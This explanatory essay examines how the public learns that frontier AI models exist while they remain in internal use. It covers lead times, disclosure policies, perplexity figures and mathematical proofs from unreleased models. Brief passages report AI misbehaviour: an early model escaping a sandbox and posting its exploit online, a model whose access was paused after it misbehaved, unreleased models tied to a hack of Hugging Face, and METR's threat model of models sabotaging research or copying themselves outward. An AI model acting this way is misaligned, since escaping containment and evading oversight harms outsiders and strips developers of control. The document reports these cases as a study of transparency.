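# How the public would learn that a powerful AI system exists

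## What would the public need to know about a powerful AI system?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models, and most people use them through products such as chat assistants, coding tools and features inside other programs. The company that trains a model, called its developer, has it before any customer does. The developer can use the model internally for months before selling it, or decide never to sell it. A powerful AI system may therefore exist, and matter, without being a product. Learning about such a system can mean several different things, and some people will learn about it long before others.

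### The stages of a model's life

During training, the developer runs a very large computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff start using the model for real work, while no one outside the organisation has access. In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected partners, governments or testers. In a general release, the developer opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays, or puts the model itself online for download.

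This hypothetical example puts dates on these stages. In 2027, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model using 3×10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps whose total is used in several laws to determine which models are covered).

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training ends | The team that built it |
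| 1 February | Internal deployment begins | Staff |
| 1 June | Limited release | Staff and 40 partners |
| 1 September | General release | Anyone who pays |

This model does real work for 212 days before the public can buy it, and for the first 120 days nobody outside the company can use it.

The date of 1 February is a simplification, because it can be unclear when a real system was deployed. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while the late part of its training was still running. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that a model can move from experiment to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. People inside a real company could therefore disagree about the date, and any reporting duty that depends on it would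 be open to the same dispute.

Not every model reaches the later stages. According to Pistillo, a developer's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, asked AI researchers what they expected to happen with models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half thought that companies would keep such models internal and a fifth thought that companies would release them. Twenty people's guesses about the future are thin evidence, but the debate has since reached AI companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported arguments at both companies over whether to deploy future frontier models only internally.

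One of the interviewed researchers described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model, keeps it in-house, and sells cheaper models distilled from it (distillation means training a small model to imitate a bigger one). Customers would then use the smaller models and might never learn that the large one exists.

Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, limits the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The narrow sense is the useful one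 for a question about hidden models. But the broad sense accounts for the fact that the 2027 developer keeps using its model internally after 1 September, and that the internal version may differ from the one on sale.

### Why the internal stage matters

A company can use a model for its own work without offering it to customers. Stix and colleagues describe a scale of internal use that starts with helping employees with their tasks, moves on to taking over parts of a workstream, and ends with a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions on whole projects and might replace entire teams. This work could be in departments such as legal or human resources. They are most concerned about AI research, where a model writes training code, produces training data and runs experiments for its successor.

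That use also affects people outside the company. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because choices made inside the company determine which systems everyone else gets later, and when. In the 2027 case, staff who start using the model in February may have built a good part of the next one by September.

The internal version can also have more freedom. Outside customers use a model through a metered interface, with filters and training to make it refuse harmful requests. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, according to Kwon and Casper. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. It is harder to establish how much freedom a given developer allows. Stix and colleagues called their account of these differences speculative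 because they lacked outside evidence. Developers have published somewhat more since then. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected customers could use, Anthropic wrote that the model was significantly more capable than any before it and was used more autonomously.

A model can also endanger people outside the company before it is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes three ways this can happen. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. The risk of theft starts as soon as the weights are worth stealing, which in the 2027 case is 1 January at the latest, a month before the model does any work.

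### Four things to know, and four groups who might know them

Someone who asks whether the public "knows about" a model could be asking whether people know that it exists, what it can do, how it is used, or when it is involved in their own dealings.

The simplest fact the public would need is that the developer has trained such a model. Explaining what the model can do takes more detail. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research, and say broadly where internal models are well ahead of public ones, for instance because of a sudden jump in skill at cyberattacks. They also want to know how the model is used, including which tasks it does, whether it typically runs for seconds or for days without a person steering it, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Finally, they ask about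 safeguards and internal rules, which help show how well the developer is managing the model.

Contact raises a personal question when someone receives an email, a phone call or a piece of software and wants to know whether an AI system produced it, and which system. A model in internal deployment can raise this question even though it has no outside users, because its work can leave the company, for example in code that ships with a product, and sometimes its actions affect outsiders directly. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

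Different kinds of knowledge about an AI system are useful for different things. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can make extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who know such pictures are possible can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, even if they don't know which company's model could have made it. This protects them a little even when they can't tell whether a particular picture came from a model, whereas knowing only a model's name would not help them.

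At least a few of a company's staff always know about its powerful AI system, though the number varies by company. Stix and colleagues consider access for the whole company, for selected teams, or for the leadership alone, as well as the odd case in which a model's only users are other AI systems. A government may also know about the system through confidential reports or its own testers, and selected partners may know, possibly under a confidentiality agreement. The information may also be public, so that anyone who looks can find it.

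When one of these groups learns something, the next does not automatically learn it too. For instance, Kwon and Casper describe how California and New York have written laws under which large developers send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. A regulator could read every summary without the public learning anything.

Knowing one kind of fact about an AI system does not mean knowing the others, as Anthropic's "Model 2" shows. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company disclosed the model in August 2026 and had no plans to release it. The public learned about its uses only in outline. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, for agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps on its own) and for generating data. The public learned less about its abilities. Anthropic described a "noticeable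 improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. None of this would help a person tell whether Model 2 had written the code in an app on their phone.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the full risk report runs to 186 pages, but part of the problem was that Anthropic did not fully know what its models could do. It wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' capabilities. Almost by definition, a few staff know that a model exists, but they may only partly know what it can do.

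A data leak revealed Mythos, and Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic's draft announcement described the model as far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities. Readers learned of the model and this claim on the same day, but had no way to check the claim. The draft also included a plan to give certain organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Other organisations could read about the danger but would get no head start.

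### Why a product is visible and an internal model is not

A company that sells a model loses control over what people find out about it. Kwon and Casper list the sources of information: the launch itself, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage, and scrutiny by competitors. In the 2027 case, these all begin on 1 September. Customers try tasks the developer never thought to test, and complain when something breaks. Academics run their own tests and publish the scores. Journalists ask how the model has affected particular people. Competitors buy access on the first morning to see how far behind they are. None of these people needs the developer's permission, and they have a fair chance of exposing any error or exaggeration in the company's own account.

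Before 1 June none of them has anything to examine. The same facts may be true of the model in March as in September, but in March only people who work for the developer can observe them. Even they may know less about the model then, because nobody has tested it. Stix and colleagues write that developers tell the public about a model's capabilities at or around its release, and that it is unclear whether models for internal use are assessed in the same way. Staff may discover what a model can do, including its dangerous capabilities, by working with it and running into failures.

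Most disclosure requirements for AI still take effect when a system is released. Other hazardous industries have to disclose information earlier. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

Internal deployment doesn't produce the steady evidence that customers produce every day, so news of an internal model depends on somebody deciding to share it or on something going wrong. Kwon and Casper write that information about internal systems flows outward only when companies choose to disclose it, which is too strong as a description of 2026. Anthropic did not choose the Mythos leak, two dozen people talked to Mills about models that their companies had not released, and nobody intended the Hugging Face hack as an announcement.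 We can learn little from the known cases about how often a model stays hidden, since such a model would not be among them.

For the 2027 model, then, the public can hear nothing from customers before September, and nothing even from partners before June. Earlier news has five ways to arrive:

- The developer can announce the model, in a blog post, a risk report or a system card (its published account of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards).
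- A law can oblige the developer to disclose the model, to a regulator or to everyone.
- Independent monitors can look for outward traces of the model, test it, or check what the developer says, as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of an Anthropic risk report.
- An employee can talk, or a document can get out by mistake.
- The model can take part in an accident or an attack that outsiders notice and manage to trace back to it.

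## How long, and how far, do internal models run ahead of public ones?

A developer's internal lead is how far its best in-house model is ahead of the best model the public can use, measured in time or in ability. In the 2027 example, the lead in time reaches seven months just before general release.

Real developers seldom publish enough dates to do that calculation. The table below lists four models from 2026 with at least one public date each. Blank cells mark unknown values.

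| Model | Training finished | First internal use | First public knowledge | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | | 24 February (early version) | 26 March (leak), 7 April (announcement) | None |
| Long-horizon model (OpenAI) | | | About 20 May | None by 20 July |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not before 28 August; pretraining about July (unofficial dates) | | 1 August | Promised for the days after 3 September |
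| Model 2 (Anthropic) | | | August | None planned |

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. News of the leak came 30 days after staff got access, and Anthropic announced the model 42 days after they did. Anthropic never released it to the public, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. In June Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with those blocks lifted. Ordinary customers therefore got a model of that class three to four months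 after Anthropic's staff did, and without its full cyber abilities.

The public learned of OpenAI's long-horizon model, which can work alone for very long periods, when OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, dates the announcement to about two months earlier. It adds that OpenAI had paused internal access after the model misbehaved, and had restored limited access several weeks before the post. The public therefore knew about the result while the model was still internal, but could read OpenAI's account of the pause only after it had ended.

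Astra reached the public faster. *GPT 6*, an unofficial page that tracks the model, estimates that its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) ended in about July, and quotes an OpenAI statement of 1 August that mentions an internal version of Astra. The page also lists a pause from 14 to 28 August in Astra's reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. If those dates are right, OpenAI was still training Astra when the public first heard of it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, on 3 September, with wider access to follow in the coming days. By the tracker's dates, outsiders began using Astra about two months after pretraining ended and less than a week after reinforcement learning resumed.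 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, lists April 2026 as the latest month covered by Astra's training data, so pretraining probably did not end before then. Even if it ended at the start of April, the wait was about five months.

### A guess of three to nine months

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, estimated the delay before any of these cases occurred. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he wrote that the public usually learns of a new frontier ability roughly three to nine months after a company has developed it. He called this a guess and gave no data.

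He measures the gap from when the capability exists, which may be well before staff get access. Mythos Preview reaches his three months only if it already had its notable abilities by 7 January, seven weeks before Anthropic's staff started using it. That is possible, since Anthropic saw early signs of strength during training, but the company did not date those signs. For Astra, OpenAI's statement of 1 August probably came no more than four months after the end of pretraining, and by the tracker's estimate no more than about one. Any ability Astra gained from later training had existed for even less time, or did not exist yet. The other two models have no start date, so they are not evidence for or against his claim.

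On this evidence, the delay before the public hears of a model is shorter than Kokotajlo guessed, or at best near the bottom of his range. His range is a better estimate of how long ordinary people wait to use a comparable model, which was three to four months in the case of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. He could also reasonably argue that the table understates the delay. A capability might appear first in an earlier internal model that nobody outside has heard of, in which case the table starts counting too late. The table also leaves out models that are still secret, which biases it towards short delays, and it covers only four cases.

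### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Dates don't measure how much better the internal model is. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published rare evidence of that difference in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He reported how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 onward, and proposed that developers use the measure to agree on limits.

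A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithm over all *N* tokens in the test:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and worse predictions score higher. The Hindustan Times describes OpenAI's test text as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. OpenAI holds this text out of training so that the models can't memorise it.

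The published values look very close together, so the last column of the table below converts each one to a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
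| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The model behind the original ChatGPT and one that began solving open problems in mathematics differ in score by ten percentage points. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

OpenAI's chart includes a score for a model that the public does not have, and that score is the important one for judging the internal lead. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and then a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. The essay's text gives no figure for that model. Pachocki writes of the 0.68 to 0.70 range as still to come, so the score is presumably above 0.70, but he doesn't give enough information to calculate the exact gap.

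OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Five days after the release, OpenAI published a chart that included a better model. A launch narrows the gap between internal and public models but doesn't close it, because the developer has usually started on the next model before the last one ships.

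How much should anyone read into the score? Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, most importantly chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.
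- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, a small drop in the score would mean a large gain in intelligence.

The omission of later training matters most here. Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though anyone who used both models knows how much changed. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. An internal model could therefore be far ahead of a public one with the same score. The long-horizon model might be an example, but we can't tell from the chart.

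Part of that flat stretch might also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart isn't corrected for the change. Such a change can shift the average loss per token a good deal. Suppose a model's losses over a file add up to 240. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, the average is 0.80. If it cuts the same file into 240 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, although the model predicted the file equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but, because the test text is small, doesn't rule it out.

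Other critics question what a good score shows. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not show that a model is accurate. Mowshowitz makes a related point about the mathematics, arguing that better text prediction may not have caused the breakthrough at 0.76 because many things were improving at once.

So far, companies' models can be compared in only one case. Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, placed the result in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested that other developers would need to report a score per byte of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Anthropic has not published such a score. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be part of the reason, because the company recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December.

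### What a few months are worth

Another way to turn time into ability is to use the trend in the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A developer that is some number of months ahead then has a model that can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(lead in months ÷ 4)

If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every four months, a three-month lead multiplies it by 2^0.75, or about 1.7, and a nine-month lead by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. When the best public model can do ten-hour tasks, the internal one can then do tasks of about 17 hours with a three-month lead, or 48 hours with a nine-month lead. Mythos Preview was announced 42 days after its first internal use, which gives a factor of only about 1.3.

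The two factors depend heavily on the doubling time. They fall to 1.3 and 2.4 if it is seven months, and rise to 2 and 8 if it is three. Progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. If that continues, a lead of the same number of months will mean a larger gap in ability each year.

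The calculation also assumes that internal models are further along the same smooth curve as public ones. Mythos Preview fits this badly, since Anthropic judged its gains to be above the earlier trend. Pachocki's account of open problems being solved one after another once OpenAI upgraded to a better model doesn't sound like a smooth curve either. A model that can do tasks 4.8 times as long also isn't 4.8 times as useful or as dangerous. The extra length might let it carry out a break-in from start to finish, yet add nothing for someone who wants a letter drafted.

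### Will the lead grow?

Safety is the reason developers give most often for holding a model back. Safety concerns kept Mythos Preview from general release. Before opening GPT-5.6 to everyone, OpenAI put it through a limited preview and what it called its most extensive evaluation period yet, with human testers and large-scale automated tests. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), and now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

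But a safety hold lengthens the lead only if it stops the release while internal work continues. Some recent holds stopped the internal work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and Anthropic says it delayed the pretraining of a recent model. During such a pause, the best internal model stops improving and the public has time to catch up. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, which is the argument for this kind of hold.

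A finding of danger doesn't always delay release by much, either. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The limited release began two days later. OpenAI had been preparing safeguards for weeks, so the release was less hasty than the dates suggest, but it is hard to call this a long delay.

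Cost can also keep a model in-house, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether cost or caution is the reason. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked, without proof, whether talk of danger was a cover story for a shortage of computing power to serve Mythos Preview to the public. If cost was the obstacle, OpenAI's prices suggest it may not last long. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra did about ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI claims better results on one test of professional work for less than a third of the total cost.

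Tighter security mostly affects what the public knows. OpenAI says that during development it kept Astra and similar models under stricter isolation and encrypted saved copies of them. Precautions like these protect against theft, but they may also mean that fewer employees see a new model. Kokotajlo expects the most advanced projects to shrink to a few teams, plus leadership and security staff. He predicts that leaders will keep their systems secret for longer than companies do now, because they fear public backlash, rivals racing harder, and a government shutting them down. He concedes that secrecy could fail if the training is hard to conceal, for instance if the model has to learn from millions of customers.

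Kokotajlo also expects the leaders to use the system to build stronger ones in the meantime. This may be the best reason to expect the lead to grow, because a model that speeds up research is most valuable to a developer whose rivals don't have it. There is limited evidence that this is already happening. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. But he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks a rush of AI-made advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

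Competition pushes developers to release sooner. Fortune (2025) described the launch of GPT-5.2 as an attempt to silence concerns that OpenAI was falling behind Google and Anthropic, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the Astra launch similarly. Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. If a developer held a model back for nine months, a rival would probably release one as good, and the best public model would then catch up even if the first developer still hadn't released its own.

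Rivalry can also lead a company to reveal a model before release. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was promoting an upcoming model called "Spud". gentic.news' *OpenAI Completes GPT-5.5 'Spud' Pretraining, Reportedly Halts Sora for Compute* relayed a commentator's claim that pretraining was complete and that staff had been told to expect the model within weeks. The claim is second-hand, but a gap of weeks would be consistent with a company wanting customers to wait for its product.

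Developers also have a financial reason to release models sooner, because an unreleased model brings in no subscriptions and they have investors to satisfy. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to pace its progress, but Mowshowitz found a line in the company's share-sale filing stating that this call does not describe Anthropic's own release timelines.

Competition and revenue push developers hardest to release abilities they can sell to everyone. If one company's coding assistant improves, the others have to respond within months. They are under much less pressure to give the public a model that can break into well-defended systems. Anthropic's two versions of its June model suggest that the public could wait a short time for models that do ordinary work better, but a long time, or forever, for the most dangerous abilities. It is less clear how long the public would wait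 for skill at AI research. Customers would pay for it, but at some point a developer may earn more by keeping that skill to itself and selling what it produces.

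## What do companies announce about their models, and when?

The public may first learn of a model from its developer's announcement. Beyond what the law requires, companies decide how much to disclose and when.

### What a launch tells the public

Companies usually introduce a model with a release post and a system card. The post is partly an advertisement and gives the best test scores, the price and the terms of access. The card is longer and less flattering. In its 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported tests of whether the model could help make biological or chemical weapons, attack computers or evade safeguards. It also included an assessment of the model's welfare and a collection of impressions from staff.

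A card mostly describes one version of a model. Developers save many snapshots during training, and Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards. Unless Anthropic noted otherwise, the results in the card came from the final snapshot with its safeguards on. Those results were useful to the partners, who would be using that version, but less useful to anyone who wanted to know what staff had been running in March. Anthropic did describe some incidents from that period. In one, recounted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an early version got out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. Anthropic chose which incidents to include, and readers can't tell what it left out.

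Testing only the public version of a model can be misleading. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help with hacking, filters pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore did about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5, the form without those filters, scored far higher on tasks such as writing exploits. An outsider with access only to Fable 5 might have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress in hacking since Opus 4.8. Anthropic's card covered both forms, so readers could see the difference.

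It is harder to find out how much a company uses its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. This is more informative than Anthropic's statement that staff used Model 2 "heavily". But the figure relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was rating its own work. A single percentage for the whole company also doesn't show whether one new model or several older ones did the work.

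### Announcing a model and keeping it back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and declined to publish the full version. Researchers disagreed over whether this was sensible caution or a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages, and it published the full model in November, when the harms it feared had not appeared. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

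For the next seven years, companies mostly added safeguards to their models and then released them. Anthropic departed from this practice on 7 April 2026, shortly after the leak about Mythos Preview. It announced the model, published the card, and gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing models as strong as Mythos Preview more widely.

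Anthropic published a system card for a model without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before. It said in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, so the company's leaders could have decided differently.

Anthropic also offered better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. It named flaws that the model had found, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers can check whether the bug is real, though the bug alone doesn't prove that the model found it without help. Other claims were harder to check. Anthropic reported that on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anyone could eventually download the full GPT-2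 model and see whether OpenAI had exaggerated, but only Anthropic's partners and a few outside testers could try Mythos Preview.

On 7 August 2026, six days after the public first heard of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber risk, Reuters reported. This gave the public 27 days' notice of a possible danger before the limited release. The warning was weak, since it meant only that OpenAI's evidence was inconclusive. But if OpenAI had waited until it confirmed the rating on 1 September, the public would have had only two days' notice.

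A company can make an announcement about a model that doesn't exist yet. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco (2026), writing for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the essay as announcing a pause in general releases. Both accounts may be right, but they would lead readers to different conclusions. If Anthropic has only delayed training, the next model doesn't exist yet, but if it has paused releases, a finished model may already be in use inside the company.

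### What the companies have promised

The examples so far were voluntary, and a company could handle its next model differently. Written policies are more reliable for the public, if they cover models the company doesn't release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Anthropic also commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The only risks that count are misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues goals that nobody intended, and the automation of research.

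The 30 days start when Anthropic itself decides that a model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Suppose the 2027 developer had adopted the same rule. If it decided this on 1 February, the first day of internal use, it would have to publish by 3 March. If it decided on 1 May, it would have until 31 May, the day before its partners get access. If it never decided this, the rule would not require it to publish anything about the model while the model stayed internal.

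The rule also leaves out hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview famous. An internal model that was extraordinarily good at hacking would not trigger publication for that reason alone, although Anthropic might decide that the ability made misalignment more dangerous. Many internal models probably fall below the threshold. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and tests but doesn't intend to release, but the public has heard very little about the others.

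Even a report published on time is slightly out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July, the longest gap the policy allows. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz commented that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic can also redact the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

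OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised less. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test powerful agents that it uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. But it promised to publish results for "major deployments", without setting a deadline or making clear whether these included internal ones. In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. It said it aimed to inform governments, but did not promise to tell the public, if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with.

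| Policy | Does internal use trigger publication? | Deadline | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, if Anthropic judges the model significantly riskier than those it has analysed | 30 days after that judgement | Its board, after consulting a trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not clearly | None | Its leadership, subject to the board |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | None | Google |

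All three companies can rewrite their own promises. OpenAI has since told Axios that it has adopted safety requirements that may delay releases, so its 2025 wording may be out of date. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, but the policy doesn't require the trust's agreement. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. The May revision changed the rules on reports about individual models, which now include the 30-day rule.

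People disagree about how seriously to take a promise like this. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation, takes a position in between in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain written promises it would not follow, and it values the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another critic, Nathan Calvin, objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding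 provisions on internal deployment.

The 30-day rule still has some value because Anthropic publicly records changes to it, so the company could not drop the rule unnoticed. But if Anthropic publishes nothing, the public can't conclude that it has no dangerous internal model, since it may not have made the determination yet.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

A company can also reveal a model by publishing something the model made. Mathematical proofs are especially useful for this, because experts can check them without access to the model.

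OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture in May 2026 was an early example. In August Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress related to the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026). In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that two mathematicians posted related papers on the same day. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

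One of the two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, works at Anthropic. On 20 November he posted a four-page note on his own website claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself. He published the proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, because a written version had passed 250,000 pages.

The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran the 17 million lines of code through several independent checking programs. They also certified that the theorem stated in the code is the Riemann Hypothesis, which a checking program can't establish by itself.

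This certificate covers the mathematics but not how Alpöge and Claude arrived at it. Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out. Exame (2026) credits a "research version", which suggests an unreleased model, but Anthropic had made no public statement when the claim first appeared. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The evidence for this is his word and a timeline he says Claude compiled.

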